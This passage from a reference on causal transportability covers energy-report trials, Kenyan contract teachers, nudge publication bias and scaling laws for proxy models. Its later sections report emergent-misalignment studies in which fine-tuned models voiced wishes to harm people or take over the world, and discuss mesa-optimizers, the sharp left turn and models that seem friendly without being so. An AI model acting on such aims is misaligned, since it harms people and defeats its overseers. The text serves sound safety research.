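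Allcott then asked whether the first ten trials could have predicted the average result of the next 101. This should have been fairly easy, because the ten trials took place in different parts of the country and included 508,000 households, and he had data on the households' incomes, education, homes and past electricity use.

The average saving in the first ten trials was about 1.7%. Allcott adjusted this figure for differences between the earlier and later sites in two ways:

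| | Average saving at the 101 later sites |
|---|---|
| Predicted by reweighting households | 1.67% |
| Predicted by a linear model | 1.92% |
| Actual | 1.26% |

Reweighting barely changed the estimate, and the linear model made it less accurate. The linear model's prediction rose mainly because 36% of homes at the later sites had electric heating, compared with 12% at the first ten, and electrically heated homes saved about one percentage point more than others. Adjusting for this was reasonable, but another difference between the sites lowered savings. For a nationwide program, the two predictions would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million and $920 million.

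The predictions for individual sites were no better. The linear model's prediction differed significantly from the actual result at 77 of the 101 sites, and Allcott found no correlation between predicted and actual savings.

### Site selection bias

Results from the first ten sites were misleading because the sites were not a random sample of utilities. Allcott calls this site selection bias. It arises when the places that adopt or evaluate a program differ from the places where others want to apply the result, in ways related to the program's effect.

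He found several reasons for this. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to buy the program, and their customers also responded more strongly. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until the program had succeeded elsewhere, and their customers saved less, perhaps because they were less engaged with the company. Utilities also tended to start with households that used a lot of electricity and had more to save. When a utility extended the program to another group of customers, the new group saved on average 0.09 percentage points less than the previous one.

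Only the last of these involved deliberately choosing the customers who would save the most. When the program was new, neither Opower nor the utilities knew much about where it would work best. Bias can therefore arise even when nobody is trying to make a program look good.

In a selection diagram for the letters, S would point at heating, customers' attitudes and the utility's ownership, all of which affect how much people save. Allcott had some measures of households' attitudes, such as whether they owned a hybrid car, but learning how a characteristic of the whole utility changes the effect requires data from many utilities. Using data from all 111 sites, he found that the utilities' characteristics explained just under a third of the decline in savings from earlier to later sites. The rest had no known explanation, so the diagram also needs an S pointing at electricity use itself, and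 the transport formula fails.

Allcott gives evidence that sites are unrepresentative in other fields too:

- Only about 2% of the 1,903 microfinance institutions in a global database had taken part in a randomized trial. They differed from the others in six of the eight characteristics he compared, including size, age and the average loan.
- Two large trials in the 1990s tested surgery on the carotid artery in the neck. They admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials reported good results, but patients at other hospitals were more likely to die, and drugs might have been better for some of them.
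- Researchers asked 200 American job training centers to take part in an evaluation, and 16 eventually agreed. The samples averaged 270 people per site, which was too few to tell whether the effects differed between sites at all.

Allcott estimated the effect of the energy reports at each site by comparing electricity use before and after they began, ignoring the control groups. These estimates were quite different from the trial results at the same sites. Predictions from trials at other sites had a smaller average error, even though the sample of trials was biased. Some economists argue that officials can learn more from imperfect evidence about their own region than from a rigorous trial elsewhere, but Allcott found the opposite, at least for an effect this small, which changes in the weather can easily hide.

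### What reweighting leaves unexplained

The energy reports might be an unusually difficult case for reweighting, because the households' characteristics revealed little about the utilities. Replication projects in psychology, in which many laboratories run the same experiment on different groups of people, provide another test. Ying Jin, Naoki Egami and Dominik Rothenhäusler analyzed 680 studies from 65 sites in *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) and found that differences in participants' measured characteristics usually didn't fully explain the differences between sites. In a selection diagram, S would still have an open path to the outcome after the analyst had conditioned on everything the laboratories recorded.

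More encouragingly, they also found that the unexplained shift between two sites was often no larger than the shift in measured characteristics, once they had put both on a suitable common scale. An analyst could therefore use the measured differences to decide how much to widen the uncertainty around a prediction. Those differences don't show whether the prediction is too high or too low, and the pattern might not hold outside psychology. In the energy trials, Allcott concluded that the measured characteristics revealed little about the unmeasured ones.

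### The same contract from another employer

A change of implementer can matter more than a change of location. Kenya planned to hire many extra primary school teachers on short-term contracts to reduce class sizes and give teachers a stronger incentive to perform well. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomized trial run as part of this reform. The trial covered 192 government primary schools in 2010 and 2011, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*.

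A program in Kenya hired new teachers on identical contracts, some employed by an international nongovernmental organization (NGO) and others by the government. Test scores rose significantly where the NGO employed the teachers, but the program had no effect where the government did. According to *Scaling Up What Works*, an earlier version of the study, the NGO's program succeeded in diverse parts of Kenya. The results therefore carried over from one region to another, but not from the NGO to the government.

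The teachers' observable characteristics explained little of the gap, which counts against the explanation that the NGO recruited better teachers. If that explanation were right, S would point at teacher quality, and researchers could adjust for qualifications and experience. *Scaling Up What Works* instead attributes the gap to implementation problems and to political forces that the expansion set in motion. S should therefore point at how the employer carries out the contract, a variable between the job offer and what happens in the classroom. Researchers cannot fully observe that variable in a government program until the government has run one. As with the Malaysian irrigation project, the intervention also changed some of the conditions it depended on.

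Vivalt's data suggest that this problem is widespread. In the 2019 version, programs run by governments had effects 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations smaller than those run by academics or NGOs. Studies with larger samples also found smaller effects, but the difference between implementers remained after she controlled for sample size. This evidence is weaker than the Kenyan trial's because nobody assigned the programs to implementers at random, and governments may take on harder tasks or work in harder places.

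### Nudges in journals and in government

An effect sometimes shrinks at a larger scale because the original estimate was too high. A nudge is a small change in how people encounter a choice, such as a reworded letter or a reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges reported in academic journals with 126 randomized trials by two "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies in the United States. On average, the nudges in journals increased the share of people who took the encouraged action by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for those tested by the nudge units (results quoted in *Generalisability*).

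Nudges have had smaller average effects in trials run by government nudge units than in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 percentage points, to selective publication made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, so the gap is weak evidence that nudges lose most of their effect when governments use them.

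Selective publication can greatly exaggerate an effect when trials are imprecise. Suppose a nudge raises take-up by 2 points everywhere, and journals publish only results that are positive and statistically significant. If a typical trial has a standard error of 4 points, its estimate must exceed about 7.8 points to be significant. The few trials that meet this threshold have an average estimate of 9.6 points, almost five times the true effect. If the standard error is only half a point, nearly every trial is significant and the published average is very close to 2. Comparing small published trials with large government ones would therefore make the effect appear much smaller in the large trials, even though it is the same in both.

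Publication bias is sampling selection bias at the level of studies. In a diagram, an arrow runs from the estimated effect to a sampling node that represents publication. Reweighting the participants by age or income can't correct this bias, because it comes from which studies were published. The differences between the nudges do need a selection node, which should point to the version of the treatment that people received.

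Selective publication probably explains less of the variation in Vivalt's collection, which includes unpublished working papers. In *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, a blog post about an early draft, she reported little sign of publication bias or of researchers trying different analyses until one gave a significant result, especially in randomized trials. Selective publication doesn't affect Allcott's data, because he had the results of every trial Opower began before February 2013.

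### What predicts successful transfer

Similarity between places helps predict whether a finding from one will hold in another, provided researchers compare the right characteristics. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2015), in *From Local to Global*, studied this using a natural experiment that occurs in every country. Whether a couple's first two children are the same sex is close to random, but parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child. Researchers can therefore use the sex of the first two children to study how another child affects the mother's employment. Dehejia and colleagues repeated this analysis with more than 100 national censuses and used the results from some countries and years to predict the others.

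Selection nodes could point to two variables here. One is having a third child, because parents in some countries care more about having both boys and girls, or particularly want a son. The other is the mother's employment, because childcare and the kinds of work available also differ across countries.

When Dehejia and colleagues extrapolated from all the available evidence, the error didn't steadily approach zero as they added more countries. It did when they instead chose the most suitable country and year for each target, based on characteristics that had predicted the errors elsewhere, such as women's labor force participation. Even then, the remaining error was meaningful compared with the size of the effect. In the version published in 2021, they found that country characteristics reduced the errors more than individual women's characteristics did. Similarly, Allcott found that data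 on utilities explained more than data on households. This is a difficulty for standard reweighting methods, which usually adjust for individual characteristics.

*Local Instruments, Global Extrapolation* extends the work to the effect of the additional child itself, using 139 censuses. Its results are moderately encouraging. With enough data from other places, the predictions were reasonably accurate, and they were more accurate when the places were similar. The effect applies only to women who had another child because their first two were of the same sex, and the characteristics of these women may differ between countries.

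In Vivalt's 2019 results, health programs and conditional cash transfers had some of the most consistent effects, while microfinance and financial training had some of the least consistent. One plausible reason is that a payment for sending a child to school acts almost directly on enrollment, whereas a loan raises income only if the borrower invests it, the business succeeds and customers have money to spend, and each of these steps may differ between settings. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect of bed nets on malaria was among the most predictable even though, as Khosrowi pointed out, bed nets also depend on people's behavior.

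Variation within a single trial can also be a sign that its result may not generalize. In an interview with Giving What We Can, Vivalt said that programs whose results varied more within a study also tended to vary more between studies. If a program helps some villages in a district and not others, it probably depends on support factors that another district may lack. Consistent results within one study are less reassuring when all the participants had the same implementer.

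The most reliable way to improve a prediction is to choose the trial sites at random from the places where the program might run. Effects in the energy trials had a standard deviation of 0.45 points between sites, so the average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically have been within about 0.14 points of the average for all 111. The average for the first ten sites was about 0.4 points too high. Random selection works even if nobody knows which mechanisms differ between sites, because it prevents those mechanisms from systematically influencing which sites are chosen. Statistical adjustment needed far more data. Allcott's predictions based on utilities' characteristics were unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and with more sites they were still less accurate than a random sample of the same size.

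Random sampling requires a list of existing sites that are willing to take part. Opower's founders had to approach 50 to 100 utilities to sign up their first ten, so they could hardly have insisted on a random sample. Even after 111 trials, the participating utilities served areas that were richer and more environmentalist than the country as a whole. The average result implied that a national program would save $1.80 billion in its first year. Allcott reduced this to $1.45 billion after adjusting for the characteristics of all 882 large utilities, and warned that the lower figure might still be biased.

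## Model scale as a difference between small and frontier models

Opower could run another trial at every new utility, but an AI developer can usually afford to train a frontier model only once. Developers therefore test changes on proxy models, which are smaller or less trained and cost far less. Suppose a team wants to know whether removing duplicate documents from the training data would raise a trillion-parameter model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The team trains pairs of small models, one on the original data and one on the filtered data, and compares their scores. The small models are the source and the trillion-parameter model is the target.

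### Two ways to draw size

The two selection diagrams below are original to this reference. The simpler one has an arrow from the filter, X, to the score, Y, and a selection node, S, pointing at Y because large models may respond to the filter differently. No variable can separate S from Y. The effect hasn't been measured in the target either, since nobody has trained a trillion-parameter model on the filtered data. The effect therefore can't be transported, however many small models the team trains.

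The alternative is to treat size, N, as a measured variable and point S at it:

S → N → Y ← X

Size is now an effect modifier, like age, and it is S-admissible. Because the target has only one size, the reweighting formula has a single term:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), n = 1 trillion)

That term is the result of an experiment on trillion-parameter models, and the team can't run that experiment. Overlap fails here for the whole target, compared with only a fifth of New Yorkers in the earlier example.

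Moving S from the score to size adds nothing by itself, because we can always combine two unrelated functions, one for small models and one for large models, into a single function that takes size as an input. The second diagram is useful only if the team also assumes something about the shape of that function.

Suppose the filter raises the score by 1.9 points at 10 million parameters, 3.2 points at 100 million and 3.9 points at 1 billion. One analyst assumes that each tenfold increase in size adds 1 point. Another assumes that each tenfold increase closes three quarters of the remaining gap to a ceiling of about 3.93 points.

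| Parameters | Measured effect | Log-linear curve | Plateauing curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 million | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 1 billion | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 1 trillion | Unknown | 7.0 | 3.9 |

The log-linear and plateauing curves each miss the three measurements by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 points, so the data don't favor either. A parabola in the logarithm of size passes through all three measurements exactly and predicts an effect of 2.4 points at a trillion parameters. Training models with 10 billion parameters would help distinguish the first two curves, since the log-linear curve predicts 5.0 points there and the plateauing curve 3.9. But the true curve could still bend between 10 billion and a trillion parameters.

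### Research on large models as causal inference

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, describe this kind of research in causal terms. They write ψ for the training recipe, which is everything the developer controls in making a model, including the architecture, the data and the optimizer settings. If a is a change to the recipe and y is an outcome, the recipe-specific effect is

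τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

The effect of a change a on an outcome y under recipe ψ, written τ(a, y; ψ), is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. A team that measures the effect with a proxy recipe ψ′ and applies it unchanged to ψ assumes that τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′), which is direct transport. If the effect varies predictably with model size, the team can instead fit a curve to results at several sizes.

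König and colleagues assess research designs by the four kinds of validity that Shadish and colleagues distinguished: internal, external, statistical (whether the estimate is reliable given a limited number of noisy runs) and construct (whether the treatment and outcome in the experiment are the ones the question is about).

Privacy experiments can use a model of the right size but test the wrong treatment, which is a problem with construct validity. Researchers want to know how much a model reveals about documents it saw once during its original training. Instead, they often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further, on a small set of documents repeated several times. Repetition increases memorization, so these experiments tend to overestimate how much the model reveals.

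In experiments with proxy models, the team can train many small models, control which ones get the filter, and use the real filter and the real benchmark. The main threat is to external validity. König and colleagues point out that proxy experiments alone can't establish whether results hold at a larger scale, so somebody has to train larger models and check. They add that researchers who announce a "scaling law" are usually claiming external validity, and the claim needs its own evidence.

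This is a version of the extrapolator's circle, because the most direct check is the experiment the team wanted to avoid. König and colleagues also accept theory and the track record of similar predictions as support. That track record varies greatly depending on what researchers try to predict.

### Predicting the loss

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. The usual scaling law for the loss is

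L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from small models. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model and its dataset became.

Predictions of loss have often been accurate. König and colleagues cite a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers predicted its performance well from proxy models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

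In 2020 Kaplan and co-authors concluded that developers with more compute should increase parameters much faster than data. In 2022 Hoffmann and co-authors concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Developers who had followed the earlier advice had made an expensive mistake by training their large models on too little text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts that later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how to count parameters and how to tune the settings of small models.

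Lourie and colleagues argue that small models have seemed unreliable mainly because they were poorly tuned. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. At each model size, 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step) were too few to recover the law, but 256 gave an accurate fit. Small models need more tuning because fewer combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

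Long extrapolations remain uncertain even with good tuning. When Lourie and colleagues estimated the same scaling law from separate samples of 128 runs, the estimates agreed near the data but differed widely on the irreducible loss, which makes up most of the loss at very large sizes.

Comparing two recipes is even harder, because the difference between them may be small. If a team predicts a loss of 2.00 without a change and 1.98 with it, and each prediction has an independent error of about 0.02, then the predicted gain of 0.02 has an error of about 0.03.

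Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two positions for a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a stable range. Putting these layers before each block ("pre-norm") gave better results than putting them after ("post-norm") at the sizes they tested. When they let each design have its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves implied that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm, but when they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. They chose pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune. Their choice agrees with current practice, but they knew that practice before they began, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

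### Designing a recipe whose settings transfer

Developers can sometimes change how they train models so that a finding from a small model carries over more easily to a large one. The best learning rate usually falls as models grow, so a rate tuned on a small model is usually too high for a large one. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, rescales the learning rates and initial parameter values of different layers according to the network's width, much as doctors prescribe a drug per kilogram of body weight so that one figure suits both children and adults. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) reports that many of the best settings then stay nearly the same as the model grows, so a developer can tune them on a small model and copy them to a large one.

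The conference version, *Tuning Large Neural Networks via Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer*, reports that settings copied from a 13-million-parameter model to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, produced better results than those published for BERT-large. Settings copied from a 40-million-parameter model did the same for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The copied settings were better than the earlier ones, but these comparisons don't show that they were the best possible at either size.

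μP was designed for changes in width, and a frontier model usually trains on more text as well. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the approach to other changes but finds that the best settings don't carry over to longer training without adjustment. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the method works mainly in the early stages of training.

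Part of the explanation is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. In the standard version, the shrinkage depends on the learning rate, so μP changes it too. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that in models trained on 20 billion tokens, the learning rate transferred well only when the shrinkage was made independent of the learning rate. Even this may not be enough when data grow along with the model, since preliminary experiments in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) suggest that transfer then becomes less robust.

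μP weakens the influence of width on the best learning rate, but not the influence of training length. A developer who also trains the large model for longer therefore needs a selection node for training length in the selection diagram.

### Choosing the training data

A team choosing between two datasets needs to know only which one is better at the target size, not by how much. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested how often small models correctly predict this, using 1,050 models trained on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds. For about 80% of pairs, the dataset that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion. Because compute grows with the square of model size in these experiments, the smaller models needed only about 2% as much compute.

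Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes gave no better decisions than ranking datasets at one size with the same compute. This is surprising, because a ranking at one size can't identify a dataset that does worse at small sizes but better at larger ones. The fitted trends did often cross, but Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to distinguish real crossings from noise. For some datasets, scores from repeated runs of the same 1-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks.

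Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found a problem with using small training runs to compare datasets. Researchers usually train on every dataset with the same hyperparameters to keep the comparison fair, but the best learning rate depends on the data. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on a widely used dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original dataset produced the better model at one learning rate and the worse model at a slightly higher one.

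They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step reduces the loss by about

g × η − c × η²

where g measures how well the training data match the test data and c is a penalty for overshooting. Suppose g = 10 and c = 100 for dataset A, and g = 8 and c = 40 for dataset B. At η = 0.01, A reduces the loss by 0.090 and B by 0.076. At η = 0.05, A reduces it by 0.25 and B by 0.30. B wins at the higher rate although A matches the test data better.

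The learning rate is therefore an effect modifier for the choice of data. In practice a separate team tunes the learning rate for the large model, so S points at it as well as at size. Wang and colleagues ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the rankings with those from larger models that they had tuned for each dataset. The rank correlation was below 0.75 when they trained the small models at standard learning rates. The correlation rose above 0.92 when they used much lower rates, where the overshooting term hardly matters.

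They also note that *DataDecide* used fixed settings for its 1-billion-parameter models, so its 80% figure may not hold for a team that tunes its final model. Neither study trained a model with more than 1 billion parameters, so the same uncertainty remains between that size and frontier models.

### From loss to abilities

Developers and safety researchers usually care more about what a model can do than about its loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. The pattern could also depend on the experimental setup. Scores on a commonsense test rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another,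 which used different models and more answer choices.

Sudden jumps in ability are the hardest case for proxy models. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. König and colleagues note that researchers can't learn anything about such an ability from proxies below the threshold, because none of them has it.

Some jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model has to get ten tokens in a row right, and its accuracy on each token rises steadily with size from 50% to 80% to 95%. If the chances are independent, its chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. An evaluator who counts only fully correct answers would see almost no success at first and then a sharp rise.

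A more sensitive measure can therefore help. On two coding benchmarks, Magnusson and colleagues could hardly predict the better dataset from the number of correct answers the small models gave. When they instead used the probability the models assigned to the correct answer, about 80% of their predictions were right. The same change didn't help on two math benchmarks, so scoring doesn't explain every jump.

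Lourie and colleagues (2026) suggest avoiding the problem by keeping the pretraining data fixed. They rely on earlier evidence that models with the same data and the same loss have similar abilities, whatever their size or architecture. If so, architecture and size affect ability only through the loss, so the loss can serve as a surrogate endpoint, as cholesterol did for heart disease. The team can then choose the architecture that reaches a given loss with less compute, without knowing which abilities a model with that loss will have.

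This reasoning fails when the training data change, because data affect ability directly as well as through the loss. A model trained on more code may program better than another model with the same loss. The method also can't help predict which abilities or dangerous tendencies a larger model will have.

### Emergent misalignment across model sizes

In 2025 Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, sometimes expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. If it depends on model size, safety tests on small models could miss it.

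In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies completed 240 sentences, such as one about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust, and another AI model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The effect is the difference between the two copies' scores, which excludes any damage that fine-tuning on secure code would also cause. The table shows the models with a statistically significant effect in at least one of two runs.

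| Model | Parameters | Loss of alignment, run 1 | Loss of alignment, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only two models showed significant effects in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between model size and the effect was 0.67. A researcher who tested only models of up to 30 billion parameters would have found little cause for concern, and would have been seriously wrong to apply that result to DeepSeek-V3.1. Extrapolating a trend from the smaller models might have been even more misleading. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Dickson and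 co-authors studied models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger ones tended to be less misaligned, although the trend wasn't statistically significant.

The correlation doesn't show that size causes the effect, because the 13 models come from several developers who used different data, architectures and later training. The two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters, but the effect was about half as large in the base version, which hasn't had the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment, even after controlling for size.

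Comparisons within one model family are more convincing because the models have more of their design and training in common. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, when Chua and co-authors fine-tuned Qwen3 models on harmful medical advice, the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model at most 9%. This is evidence that size has an effect, at least within that family and size range.

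The same fine-tuning may also affect some models more than others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a comparison of eight open models, suggests that one of them barely became misaligned because the fine-tuning method had less effect on it. The amount of effective training matters because misalignment tends to appear late. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, the affected models had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. If large models learn the task sooner, the same number of training steps leaves them more time to become misaligned. In a selection diagram, S would also point to how far each model had trained after learning the task. Comparing models that had trained equally far past that point would show how much of the size trend remains.

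### What else changes with size

A diagram in which S points only at size is rarely right for two finished models. Under a common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens, and one with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion. A team can fill the smaller dataset from its best sources, but for the larger one it may have to accept lower-quality text or repeat documents. König and colleagues cite several studies in which scaling laws held only while the mix of training data stayed the same.

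Small and frontier models also differ in their training after pretraining. Developers train the models they release to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but a small model used to guide pretraining decisions may get no later training. S should then point to size, data and later training, and the effect of a change may depend on all three.

Release dates also confound comparisons of published models. Larger models are often newer, and König and colleagues cite evidence that developers of newer models increasingly choose training data that resemble benchmark tasks. Researchers who compare an old small model with a new large one may therefore attribute to size a gain that came from the data. Some companies also test many versions privately and publish only the best score, which can distort the comparison.

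Researchers could adjust for some of these differences if they knew how each model was built and trained. But König and colleagues note that companies routinely keep even the parameter counts of proprietary models secret, and that developers of open models often don't disclose their data mix. Schreiber and Goldstein had to use an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, so their correlation depends partly on an unconfirmed figure.

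An outsider who doesn't know how two models' training data differ has to draw a selection node at data and can't reweight to correct for the difference. The developer can avoid this by training a series of models that differ only in size, with the same data mix and the same later training. Outsiders can do something similar with public collections such as *DataDecide*, whose largest models have only 1 billion parameters.

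## The analogy from evolution to gradient descent as a causal diagram

Small and large language models come from the same kind of training, but some AI researchers also draw conclusions about future models from a much more distant source, human evolution. Natural selection favored genes that spread, which biologists measure by inclusive genetic fitness. This counts a person's own offspring and, to a lesser extent, those of relatives. Yet humans use contraception, and they went from stone tools to landing on the moon in a short time by evolutionary standards.

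Researchers draw two conclusions from evolution. One is that optimizing a system for one objective can produce an agent that pursues others. The other is that a system's capability can jump abruptly without a matching improvement in its alignment, the agreement between its aims and those its makers intended. Each conclusion needs its own test, because a model could have the wrong aims and still improve gradually, or improve suddenly and keep the right ones.

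### From existence proof to forecast

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues present the conclusion about aims in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a training process such as gradient descent a base optimizer. If it produces a model that itself searches for actions that serve some goal, that model is a mesa-optimizer. In their example, evolution is the base optimizer and the human brain is a mesa-optimizer whose goals don't include spreading genes. In a footnote they call the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

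Their main argument doesn't depend on evolution. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors and one whose goal is to reach red things behave identically in training, and their behavior differs only in a maze with blue doors. This resembles the hidden coin, where two models fitted all the data but made different predictions about what would happen next.

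In 2022 Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, based a forecast on both conclusions. He expects some system to become able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, far outside its training, and its alignment to fail at the same moment. He calls this the "sharp left turn". Apes ate because they were hungry, and their descendants didn't start eating for the sake of genetic fitness when they became able to reason about it. Soares explains this by saying that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, while nothing comparable pulls a system's aims toward ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a similar reason that year, in a passage quoted in Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Training corrects a false belief because the belief leads to failed predictions, but it has no such way to correct an aim that happens to fit every training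 case.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book uses evolution to argue against the idea that selecting for friendly responses will give us friendly AI. An online supplement to the book, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, is more cautious. It warns against generic biological analogies and says even a second run of evolution, starting from roughly the jellyfish stage, would almost certainly turn out differently.

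### Drawing the diagram

The following diagram is original to this reference. Its longest path is

outer optimizer → information per update → inner learning → inheritance → capability → change of environment → aims

Inner learning also affects capability directly. The training signal, information per update and inner learning each also have a direct arrow to aims, and the training signal has one to inner learning. The outer optimizer is the process that shapes the system over the long run, and inner learning is whatever the system then learns by itself. Inheritance is how much of that learning passes to its successors. Capability changes the environment because a more capable species or model has new options.

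| Variable | Human evolution | Training an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer optimizer | Natural selection among genomes | Gradient descent on parameters |
| Training signal | Survival and reproduction wherever people happened to live | Prediction errors and rewards that developers choose |
| Information per update | A handful of bits per generation, in a genome of about 750 megabytes | An adjustment to each of billions of parameters for every batch |
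| Inner learning | A brain's learning over a lifetime | What a model works out while it runs |
| Inheritance | Little before culture, a great deal since | Human writing from the start |
| Change of environment | People transformed their surroundings with nobody supervising | Deployment under whatever supervision developers maintain |

All six rows contain suspected differences, so S points at all six variables. It doesn't yet point at aims or capability. Omitting those two arrows means assuming that a brain and a neural network with the same values of the other variables would have the same aims and capability.

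Even this generous assumption doesn't give us a usable transport formula. The variables with arrows into aims are S-admissible, but no human population has had the values these variables take in AI training. Overlap therefore fails for the whole target, as it did for model size. A conclusion can carry over only if it holds whatever values these variables take, or if we know how it changes with them.

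The table also assumes a particular matching of the two processes. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* points out that selection acts on the brain's architecture, starting parameters and learning rules, all of which AI developers choose themselves. Gradient descent would then belong in the row for inner learning, and learning within a human lifetime would be a closer source than evolution. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, prefers the table's matching, in which human learning corresponds to in-context learning, where a model learns from the text in its context window.

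### Testing the conclusion about aims

The weakest form of the conclusion about aims needs no transport, because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that optimizing for an objective always produces an agent that wants that objective. The claim that AI training will probably also produce an agent that doesn't want its training objective is much stronger, and it requires a mechanism that evolution and AI training share.

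Hubinger and colleagues suggest one. A base optimizer can spend its effort on tuning good habits for every situation, or on building a system that searches for a good action when the situation arises. Let P be the total effort, N the number of very different situations, x the amount of searching the system does itself, and f(x) the effort needed to build such a system. The effort that benefits each situation is

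(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose each unit of searching takes 10 units to build. Adding one then takes 10 / N away from the habits in each of N situations and adds 1, so it helps only if N is greater than 10. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy model, but nothing in it is specific to biology. It gives some reason to expect inner search wherever the tasks are diverse enough.

The analogy doesn't show what the search will be for, and the difference in information per update between evolution and gradient descent matters here. DNA specifies a brain only indirectly, so evolution had to compress whatever it put there. Hubinger and colleagues think this pressure favors mesa-optimizers, because a search procedure is a compact substitute for a long list of habits. Gradient descent sets each parameter directly, so it lacks that particular pressure.

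*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* draws a more worrying lesson from the same bottleneck. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and the simplest way for a small genome to do this was to build people who really were good friends. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so a model can seem friendly without being friendly. Critics of the book answer that finer updates also give developers finer control. A language model readily learns concepts such as human welfare, and later training can tie its behavior to them, whereas no genome encodes the concept of genetic fitness.

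People agree that this mechanism differs but disagree about the direction of the effect, which a selection node can't show. Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently deny that human friendliness will carry over and still expect bad aims, because there are far more ways to miss an objective than to arrive at friendship. Their argument rests on that imbalance, and evolution only illustrates it. Specific bad aims are no easier to transport than friendliness. *The Selfish Machine* considers whether intelligent aliens would want to dominate us because they too had evolved by natural selection. In a model that didn't evolve, a desire to dominate would need some other cause.

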